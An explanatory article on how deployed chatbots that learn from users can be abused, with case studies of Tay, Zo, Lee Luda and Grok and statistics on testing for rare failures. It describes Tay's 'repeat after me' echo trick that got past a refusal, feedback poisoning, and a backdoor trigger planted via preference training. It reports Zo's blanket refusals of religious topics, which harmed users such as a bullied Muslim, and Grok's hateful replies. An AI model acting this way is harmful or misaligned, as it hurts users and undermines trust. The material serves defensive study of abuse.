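# Releasing AI systems that learn from their users: how abuse is anticipated, tested for and contained

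## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn from its users?

A learning system is a deployed AI system whose later behaviour depends on what its users have put into it. Examples include a chatbot that its developer retrains on last month's conversations and an assistant that keeps notes about a person between sessions, even if its model is never retrained. Anyone who can type into such a system has some influence over how it will act later and can abuse that influence, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay in 2016.

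Developers accept the risk because real users provide the best evidence of what users want. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made this case for a chatbot that Meta opened to the public. It argued that paid workers can write training conversations, but the cost limits how many, and the workers stick to the topics in their instructions. Members of the public choose their own topics and provide far more conversations for free, though some of them have bad intentions.

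### The frozen model

A frozen model, unlike a learning system, does not change as people use it. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and code that uses them to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early on, the model's predictions are largely random. As it processes more text, the training software repeatedly makes slight changes to the parameters until words like "right" and "around" come out as likely. In a frozen model, the parameters stay fixed once the developer stops training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do change, starts from the observation that the parameters of deployed models typically remain fixed.

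A chatbot can respond to what its user typed five minutes ago without the model changing, because the software gives the model the earlier messages again along with each new one. When the conversation ends, the software stops including that text.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the difference down compactly. They describe an agent (a language model that can also take actions through software tools) by its state $S = (\theta, M)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $M$ for any memory kept outside them. In a static agent neither part changes when a session ends, so the agent that starts session $j+1$ is identical to the one that started session $j$. An agent that learns has an update rule $F$, which takes the old state and the record of the session, $C_j$, and produces a new state:

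$$S_{j+1} = F(S_j, C_j)$$

A hostile user of a frozen model can affect only the conversations they take part in, but if the system has an update process $F$, they can also affect other people's conversations. This is true whether $F$ runs automatically or engineers start a training job by hand. Chen and colleagues use "self-evolving" only for agents that update themselves as they run, while "learning system" covers both cases.

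### Who supplies the lessons

An open environment is a setting, such as a public website, where anyone may use the system and the developer does not choose their inputs. A trial with forty paid testers is not an open environment. Openness is a matter of degree. Meta limited BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States who accepted its terms, but it did not choose what they typed.

The largest consumer chatbots are open environments, and their developers train on users' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of the privacy policies of six US developers, found that all six appear to do so by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic gave its consumer users a choice about this in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*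 (2025). Both companies exclude business services by default to protect confidentiality. As a result, the training conversations come mostly from consumer products, where the developer knows least about who is typing.

An adversarial user is a person who uses a system's ordinary interface to make it behave in ways its developer did not intend. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists "query access", the ability to send inputs to a model, separately from "training data control", the ability to insert or alter some of the examples it learns from. In a system that learns from its users, query access also gives a person a little training data control, because what they type can become one of those examples.

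### Four channels from input to behaviour

User input can change later behaviour by four routes, and they differ a good deal in speed, reach and reversibility.

| Channel | What changes | How soon | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on conversations | Parameters | When the developer releases the retrained model | Everyone who uses that version | Restore an earlier version, or retrain without the bad data |
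| Preference training on ratings | Parameters | When the developer releases the retrained model | Everyone who uses that version, whether or not they rate anything | As above, and discard the bad ratings too |
| Test-time learning | Some parameters | During use | One session, one user or everyone, depending on who shares the updated parameters | Reload the saved parameters |
| Stored memory | Notes outside the model | From the next message or session | Usually one user; more if several share the notes | Delete the note and whatever the system derived from it |

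The simplest way for a deployed system to learn from its users is retraining on their conversations. The developer gathers transcripts, prepares them and trains the model further. Some methods teach the model to imitate users' words more directly than others. Where the two sides of a conversation play similar roles, as in small talk, Shuster and colleagues note that the human's lines can serve directly as examples for the model to imitate. This is efficient, but it is also the arrangement most exposed to abuse, because the system learns to say whatever people type. It suits an assistant badly, because the assistant would learn to make requests of its own. Developers of assistants can instead use less direct signals, such as a user's written complaint after a poor answer.

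Preference training adjusts a model to produce more of the answers people rate well and fewer of those they rate badly. In the common version that NIST sets out, people first compare alternative answers to the same question. The developer uses those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would like an answer they have not seen. The main model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training doesn't specify what was good about an answer, so the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the raters favoured, including things they favoured for poor reasons.

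The comparisons in NIST's diagram are a small, high-quality set from people working for the developer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons similarly collect judgments from the public. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* likewise lists material submitted through its thumbs button as data the company may train on. Neither company's policy discloses how much weight ratings are given in training.

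Ratings can improve a chatbot's replies. Shuster and colleagues describe an experiment in which crowdworkers chatted with an earlier BlenderBot and rated its responses. Human evaluators judged 33.2% of the bot's responses good before it learned from the feedback, and 36.1% or 37.8%, depending on the technique, after it learned from good-or-bad ratings alone. Learning from corrections to the specific component that had failed, such as the search query, raised the figure to 42.0%, and using both kinds of feedback raised it to 47.0%. The crowdworkers were paid and followed instructions, so the results show how much honest feedback can help, but not what feedback anonymous users would give.

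Both of these channels work in batches. Shuster and colleagues put an asterisk on "continually" in their title to explain that training would happen in successive large batches and that the model "is not updated online". The gap between batches can be short, but any gap gives the developer a chance to check for problems. The coding-tool company Cursor describes producing a new version of its model from user interactions every five hours.

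In test-time learning, the system updates some of its parameters on the inputs it receives while in use, so the change takes effect at once. This is still unusual in deployed language models. Chen and colleagues list parameters among the things a self-evolving agent can update, along with memories, tools and workflows. They mention adapters as one form, which are small sets of extra parameters loaded on top of the main model. A hostile user with a separate adapter harms mainly themselves, but if everyone shares one, that user can affect everyone much as they could through retraining, and there is no pause to inspect the change first.

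Stored memory changes a system's replies by adding text to the model's input, without changing its parameters. BlenderBot 3 had a simple form of this. When a user typed "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the system could save the summary "I have a black cat" and later retrieve it and add it to the model's input. A saved note can affect replies as soon as the next message, and normally affects only one person's conversations. Some designs share notes among users or agents, so a note planted in one session can appear in a stranger's. Attacks on memory exploit this sharing.

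A saved note is easier to remove than what a model has learned in its parameters, because someone can find the note and delete it, while no single parameter holds a given conversation. NIST describes two ways to make a trained model "unlearn" data, both developed so that people could withdraw their personal records. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch, or from a copy saved before the data went in. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. A developer who discovers poisoned training data has the same two options. Deleting the source text does not undo past training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but training runs already in progress and models already trained still include it.

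### The update loop, one night at a time

The update loop is the path from user input to changed behaviour, through collection, filtering and learning. Suppose a bus company puts a chatbot on its website and retrains it every night on the day's conversations and ratings. A few dozen people decide, as a joke, to make it tell passengers that the number 9 bus no longer runs.

During the day they type the claim in many different wordings, and give a thumbs-down whenever the bot recites the number 9 timetable. The first chance to stop them is at the input. BlenderBot 3 ran a safety classifier and a keyword list over users' messages as well as its own replies, and changed the subject when either flagged a message. Filters like these look for abuse, so a polite falsehood about a bus would probably pass. Limiting the number of messages and ratings per account would do more to stop them.

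The company's servers then collect the conversations. The company could choose not to collect some of them, such as those from visitors who have not signed in. Consent settings, which protect users from the company, won't filter out people who want to influence training, because those people will leave sharing switched on.

At eleven in the evening, a filtering program prepares the data. It can drop near-identical messages, check factual claims against the official timetable, and look for accounts whose ratings are oddly uniform. The last check only works while messages are still linked to accounts. Removing that link helps protect privacy (Anthropic, for one, de-links chats from user IDs before it uses them), so the check has to run first. The company should not expect to catch everything, since NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a large training set may be very difficult.

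When training starts at midnight, the company can limit the damage by mixing the day's conversations with a larger, fixed set that it trusts, so that one day's input can change the parameters only so much. By three in the morning, training has produced a candidate, which need not become the public chatbot. Chen and colleagues treat proposing an update and committing it as separate steps, with "no update" always among the options, and they point out that evidence that an update is useful is not permission to use it more widely. So the company tests the candidate on a set of questions, which will catch the prank if one of them is about when the next number 9 leaves, but not if they are all about politeness.

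The new version goes live at five. The company can still contain the error if it first shows that version to a small share of visitors and keeps yesterday's version ready to restore. Otherwise, the chatbot wrongly tells the first commuters that their bus has been cancelled. Some of them later ask the chatbot about the cancellation or repeat it as fact, and those sincere messages are added to the next night's training data.

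By then, restoring yesterday's version is not enough, because the false claims are still in the logs and the bot would learn them again in the next run. The company has to pause the nightly job until it has removed both the data and the model that learned from it.

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and misuse

The prank on the number 9 is data poisoning, which means planting examples in the data a system learns from to change what it learns. It is called feedback poisoning when done through thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, and memory poisoning when done through an assistant's stored notes. People often confuse poisoning with two other kinds of abuse, both in the press and in casual discussion.

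A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. For example, a visitor might trick the bus chatbot into writing an obscene poem about a driver. The visitor could embarrass the company by posting a screenshot, but the next visitor would still get the same chatbot. A frozen model is as vulnerable to jailbreaks as any other.

Misuse means using a working system for harm. For example, a thief who asks which stops are quietest after the last bus might get a correct and polite answer. Filtering the training data better or refusing obscene requests more firmly would not have prevented this.

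Jailbreaks, misuse and poisoning can contribute to one another. NIST treats the jailbreak as a technique and "misuse enablement" as one of the goals it can serve, since people often bypass a model's restrictions to obtain something harmful. Poisoning can also create jailbreaks. NIST cites research in which planted examples in preference training gave a model a hidden trigger phrase that unlocked forbidden answers for anyone who typed it. In a learning system, a jailbreak's effects may also outlast the conversation. If the obscene poem goes into the night's training data with a thumbs-up attached, it becomes an example for the next version to follow. If someone recognises the transcript as a jailbreak, it can instead help defend the system. Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review for purposes that include training the models its safeguards team uses to detect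 abuse.

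## What happened to Tay, and has it happened again?

Microsoft opened its chatbot Tay to the public on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Users dictated many of the worst posts word for word, and nobody outside Microsoft has shown that Tay learned any particular post from the public. There is therefore little public evidence for the common claim that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist, which would make it a case of data poisoning.

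### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay was an experiment in casual conversation, aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Neff and Nagy (2016) write in *Talking to Bots* that it told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games and commented on selfies. Microsoft had trained it partly on material from improvisational comedians.

The company also promised that Tay would improve with use. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. These are two kinds of learning, and mainly the first lets a hostile user affect strangers. Microsoft combined them on Tay's website, promising a smarter Tay "so the experience can be more personalized for you" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). It did not explain how either worked.

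A few hours after the launch, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks, and urged others to flood the bot with racist and misogynistic language. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about a hundred a minute over sixteen hours. Neff and Nagy give a lower figure, about 93,000 as of late April, possibly because Microsoft had deleted many offensive posts by then. Tay signed off shortly after midnight.

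A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, and Microsoft took it offline again.

Microsoft's main account of the failure is a blog post of 25 March 2016, "Learning from Tay's introduction", by Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft Research. Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. He apologised and said a group of people had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Lee conceded a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not say what the oversight was, and Microsoft never published the vulnerability.

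Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testers with that aim check whether people enjoy the conversation, and a bot can do well even if nobody tries to make it post something vile. Microsoft may have done hostile testing too, since Lee also wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse, but he did not describe any test in which people deliberately attacked the bot.

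The live version of Tay had some filters. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft who said that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Ars Technica reported that it also gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Fortune (2016), however, reported that Microsoft had apparently put no automated filters on specific terms. These accounts are compatible if Microsoft had picked out a few sensitive topics by hand. The Holocaust seems not to have been one of them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that when a user asked whether it had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

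### Echoes, captions and unprompted posts

The simplest way to make Tay post something offensive was to type "repeat after me" followed by the offensive words. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way. BuzzFeed News traced one exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then got around this refusal with "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark.

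The AI Incident Database's retrospective describes this command as a built-in function. Microsoft hasn't confirmed that, but it is plausible because chatbots had used such tricks for years. Fortune compared Tay to SmarterChild, a chatbot of the early 2000s that also repeated users' statements. Whether or not the command was built in, a chatbot with the same command would have posted the same words even if it couldn't learn from users. The echoes are therefore evidence that adversarial users abused a feature, but they can't be used to judge whether Tay was learning.

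A second feature failed in a similar way. Tay could draw a circle around a face in a photograph and post a caption over it. Users sent it pictures of Hitler, and it captioned them as it would an ordinary selfie.

The posts that nobody dictated are more likely to have come from learning. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It called feminism a cancer but also said that it loved feminism. It both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and The Verge noted that no user had asked it to repeat either remark. On the first day, Tay made a crude remark about rape to a writer for MIT Technology Review who had done little more than doubt its abilities.

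There are at least three explanations for posts like these. First, Tay could have picked up the associations before launch, from the "relevant public data" that Microsoft said it had used, and combined them clumsily. The Gervais reply seems to fit this explanation, since it reads like a stock sentence with the wrong names in it. Second, Tay could have been following the tone of the conversation, as a model can even when it is no longer learning. Third, it could have been reusing what other people had typed to it that day. Neff and Nagy report that Tay and its Chinese predecessor stored "conversation scenarios" and searched them for possible answers. If Microsoft was adding Twitter users' messages to that store as they arrived, Tay could have repeated one person's insult in a reply to someone else.

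Separating the three would require asking the same questions, in fresh conversations, of the version of Tay that Microsoft launched and the version it switched off. Only Microsoft could have run this test, and it has published no such comparison.

Microsoft's own statements do not settle the matter either. In the first, which The Verge printed, the company blamed learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later one, which appears in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it complained of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a feature than a training process. Lee then referred to a vulnerability without naming it.

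The strongest evidence that Tay learned from its users came four years later, in 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* lists "the Microsoft Tay poisoning" among the catalogue's case studies, and the catalogue's *Case Studies Page* states that Tay used its interactions with users as training data. Microsoft helped write the catalogue, so this is good evidence that Tay had an update loop, but it doesn't identify any post that resulted from the loop. BuzzFeed News asserted that Tay had absorbed the abuse and begun to produce it unaided, but the examples it described were echoes and captions. Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned.

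### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Lee said in Microsoft's defence that the company would do everything it could to limit technical exploits, but could not fully predict how people would misuse a system without learning from mistakes. He argued that AI systems learn from both good and bad interactions with people, so the difficulties are "just as much social as they are technical".

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, rejected this. They had argued in 2008 that people who deploy a software agent are not excused by their ignorance of how it would eventually behave. Software that learns from the public will change in ways its developer cannot predict, and the developer knows this before release. They reasoned that the developer therefore has to prepare for bad behaviour even when it cannot say what form the behaviour will take. On this view,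 Microsoft is not excused because the particular attack surprised it, since it should not have released something so unpredictable to the public.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Lee meant that nobody could list every attack in advance, and Miller and colleagues meant that anyone could have expected some attack. Both claims are true. The practical question is whether Microsoft would have known what to do if it had expected trouble without knowing what kind.

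Miller and colleagues wanted controlled trials with volunteers, outside review of the kind that universities require for experiments on people, and longer testing before release. They also wanted staff to watch the bot closely for at least its first day, and claimed that this would have kept every offensive post from the public. That is only true if someone approves each post before it appears. At a hundred posts a minute and five seconds per post, this would take about nine people at a time, and more at busy moments. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, though Tay would have replied more slowly. Less convincingly, they suggested Candid, an app whose software learned to classify users' posts but did not write any, as a safer way to gain the same kind of understanding. Candid avoided Tay's risk because it did not converse with users, but conversation was what Microsoft wanted to study.

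The echo command does not fit either side's argument. It does the same thing every time, so the unpredictability of learning software does not explain it. Lee's point about human ingenuity does not apply either, since a tester needed only to type a slur after "repeat after me" and read the reply. If this was the vulnerability, ordinary software testing could have found it before launch.

Published research had also shown how people treat chatbots. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, which found that users tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. They also cite a 2015 study, which found that people regularly used swear words and sexual words with chatbots. Twitter's harassment problem was well known too. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Joanna Bryson (2016) gave Microsoft credit for owning its mistake but thought it "certainly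 should have known better", because the state of the art was already higher. Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Tay insulted, wrote that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Designers now work through that question by writing abuse cases, which describe harmful interactions alongside the intended uses.

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and sorted them by theme. Some people treated Tay as a victim, naive and corrupted by Twitter. Others treated it as a threat and referred to *Terminator*. Neff and Nagy found both views unsatisfying, since the first blames only bad users and the second only runaway technology. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that users and a machine produce between them. Tay's posts depended on the features its designers built and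 on what people imagined a chatbot was for, and the designers and users imagined different purposes.

Neff and Nagy studied how people saw Tay. They say outright that they were not trying to explain its inner workings or why it became antisocial, so their study cannot show that Tay learned anything. It does bear on whether the abuse could have been foreseen. Microsoft built Tay to entertain, but some of the public saw it as a toy to break or a way to show what Twitter was like. A company can test every feature against its own idea of the product without learning what those people will do.

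### What XiaoIce could tell Microsoft

Microsoft had evidence that a bot like Tay could work well with the public. It had launched a similar one, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. By 2016 XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations, according to figures from Microsoft's team cited by Neff and Nagy. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without seeing anything like what happened on Tay's first day.

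This is the best argument on Microsoft's side. Two years and billions of conversations are far more testing than most products get, and they gave the company some experience of the public before it launched Tay.

But that experience was with a different public. Vanian pointed out that XiaoIce took its language from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably shut down anyone who tried what Tay's attackers did. Neff and Nagy noted that Chinese social networks were less public than Twitter, which would give a prankster a smaller audience. XiaoIce's long quiet record under those conditions shows that millions of people enjoyed the bot, but not that it could withstand a group trying to corrupt it, because few such groups had the chance. Lee wrote that Microsoft had wanted to see whether a bot like XiaoIce would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment".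 So the company knew the environment was different, but the question it mentions asking was about the bot's appeal.

Tay and XiaoIce differed in language, training data, platform and users, so comparing them can't show which of these made the difference. XiaoIce also got into trouble in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent removed it from its QQ messaging service after it gave users unpatriotic answers.

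On balance, XiaoIce helps explain Microsoft's confidence but does not justify it. Although the company could not have predicted the details of the attack from its Chinese data, it could have seen that the data contained hardly any attacks.

### What Zo gave up

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016. Zo dealt with sensitive subjects mainly by refusing to discuss them. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who wrote about Zo for Quartz in 2018, found that it would discuss Christianity but not the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the mention was friendly or neutral. Zo replied sympathetically when she said that she got bullied, but when she said that she got bullied for being Muslim, it told her that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

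Blocking words protects the company from embarrassing screenshots, but it harms the people whose lives those words describe. Someone who mentions their faith in passing gets the same refusal as someone who came to attack it.

The block was also unreliable. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Qur'an was violent. A filter that checks only the user's message for forbidden subjects will let a question about healthcare through, and the bot can then raise a forbidden subject itself. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

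### Lee Luda

In December 2020 a South Korean start-up, Scatter Lab, released a chatbot called Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Around 750,000 people used it within a few weeks. Some of them swapped advice online about how to draw it into sexual conversations, and others posted screenshots in which it expressed disgust at lesbians and other minorities. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended it in January 2021.

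Luda's offensive remarks resembled Tay's but had a different origin. Luda selected its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won. The commission found that the company had developed the bot with about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of its earlier apps, one of which analysed couples' chats, and that it had not obtained proper consent.

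So when Luda insulted a minority, it was most likely sending a sentence that a real person had once typed to a friend or partner. The prejudiced sentences were already among its stored replies before the first Messenger user arrived. Users could bring them out with a leading question, since a system that looks for the most fitting reply will tend to find one that agrees. Filtering incoming training data after release would have made no difference.

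A few days before the suspension, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote that the company had expected users to harass the bot and had blocked certain keywords in advance. He said that it planned to train on the hostile conversations later, with people labelling which remarks were acceptable. Such labelling is a sensible precaution against poisoning, but the bot's problems had a different cause.

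### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it in public posts on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler in a series of replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the replies that day and published an explanation on 12 July.

According to xAI, a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for about sixteen hours. (A chatbot's developer places such instructions in the model's input ahead of whatever the user writes.) The company's engineers ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, and named three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI wrote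 that together these lines made Grok prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

If this is right, xAI gave Grok bad instructions, which made it echo the posts around it. Users' posts did not change Grok's parameters, so in that sense it did not learn from them. But one user could still affect the answer another user got, because a hateful post became part of the input for later replies in the same thread. The fix was quick because xAI could remove the instructions without having to find poisoned data or retrain the model.

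There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's explanation, which comes from the company alone and rests on experiments that outsiders can't repeat. A few days before the incident, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July but did not include it among the three it blamed. Grok's training may also have contributed more than xAI acknowledged, since another model with the same three lines might have matched a rude tone and still refused to praise Hitler.

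Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That also fairly describes Tay's echo command, but not the scandal over Grok's image tool in early 2026, in which people misused a working feature to undress real women in photographs. The July failure was easier to foresee than Tay's because xAI had told a chatbot to reflect the tone of people's posts on the same platform where Microsoft had tried something similar nine years earlier.

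## Why do laboratory tests miss what open release brings out?

Microsoft tested Tay with diverse groups of users, but strangers on Twitter still got it to post offensive messages within a day of its release. The public makes far more attempts than any team of testers, some users deliberately search for failures, and those who succeed tell others how. A learning system also changes after release, so people may be attacking a version the developer never tested.

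### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the bus company from the earlier example sends its chatbot 10,000 test messages and gets no offensive replies. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen message gets an offensive reply. If the tests are independent, a chatbot with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The company can reject any value of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest value it can't reject satisfies

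$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for the failure rate $p$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003. On a service that handles a million requests a day, that is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries that a deployed model might process every day. At a billion queries a day, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with up to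 300,000 failures a day.

The second calculation concerns a user who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a probability of $p = 0.001$ of causing a failure, $k = 1{,}000$ attempts have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A determined person could type a thousand messages over a few evenings, and a script could send them in minutes. A tester who tried ten times would have a 1% chance of seeing the same failure.

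The second formula can overstate the danger. Some systems always give the same answer to the same message, so sending it a thousand times is no more likely to cause harm than sending it once. But both calculations are about right for users who vary their messages without learning from the replies.

### Users who search and users who share

Adversarial users learn from the system's replies. They keep the wording that nearly worked, change part of it and try again, so their chance of success rises with each attempt. If the first attempt has a 0.001 chance of success and each failure adds another 0.001, a user has a 63% chance of succeeding within 44 attempts. If the chance stayed at 0.001, reaching 63% would take 1,000 attempts.

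The $3/n$ bound also fails when users search for failures, because it covers only messages like the ones in the test. If nobody in the test was trying to make the chatbot offensive, 10,000 clean results are very little evidence of how it will respond to people who are. Such people can make up a large share of the public. Meta classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's conversations as adversarial. They can also adapt to any protection the developer adds, as researchers have done with many published defences.

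Users can share prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, so others don't have to find them independently. This happened once a few people had seen that "repeat after me" worked on Tay, and Lee Luda's users swapped advice in the same way. Suppose a thousand visitors each try their own idea on the bus chatbot, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. On average, one succeeds. If that person posts the wording online and it works half the time, the next thousand visitors who paste it in will produce about 500 failures. The failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

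When users share messages that make a system fail, the failure rate of the worst message anyone has found matters more than the average over all messages, because people will send the worst one. A test that tries each message once and counts the failures measures only the average.

### Forecasting the worst message

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst query will be among many more queries than a developer can test. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this probability by generating many replies to the same query and counting the bad ones. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, the developer can instead calculate it directly from the probability the model gives to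 each successive word of that sentence. Two queries that both pass an ordinary test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as three in a thousand and one in a billion.

Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. It roughly estimates the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, though the actual highest exceeds it about 63% of the time (by the repeated-attempts formula with $p = 1/n$ and $k = n$). Jones and colleagues found that $Q_p(n)$ grows in a regular way as $n$ increases, so a developer can measure the growth on a small test and extrapolate to larger $n$.

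Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 divides the exponent by 1.5, from $-6$ to $-4$. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
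|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer who generated one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. But among a million queries, the worst is forecast to produce a failure about once in every fifteen tries, which is often enough to be worth sharing.

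To do this with real data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which increases with $p$ but spreads out the tiny values. They write $S(\psi)$ for the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of $S$ is close to a straight line at high scores:

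$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $Q_\psi(n)$, is by definition the point where $S = 1/n$. Substituting this gives $-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$, and therefore

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Here $a$ is negative, so the score rises with $n$. (Jones and colleagues print $b$ with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The formula $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$ converts the score back into a probability.

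To check the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these made up 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten.

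The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. But many of the probabilities were so small, some near $10^{-40}$, that a thousandfold error would make no practical difference. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model could give the same harmful information in many different words.

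In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write at least 100 complete replies to each query and checked whether they contained a key term. They looked at cases in which no test query worked more than half the time but some query in the larger set did. The forecasts correctly warned of this in 75% of those cases.

They also forecast the chance that at least one reply goes wrong when each query gets a single reply. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, this chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which reduces to the repeated-attempts formula when all the $p_i$ are equal. It could be high even when no single query worked reliably. Blocking the few worst queries would then not be enough, because the many weaker ones could together still make a bad reply likely.

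The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Predicting what happens in a day of a billion queries from a thousand tests would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue, but they judged it too expensive to generate the millions or billions of queries needed to check.

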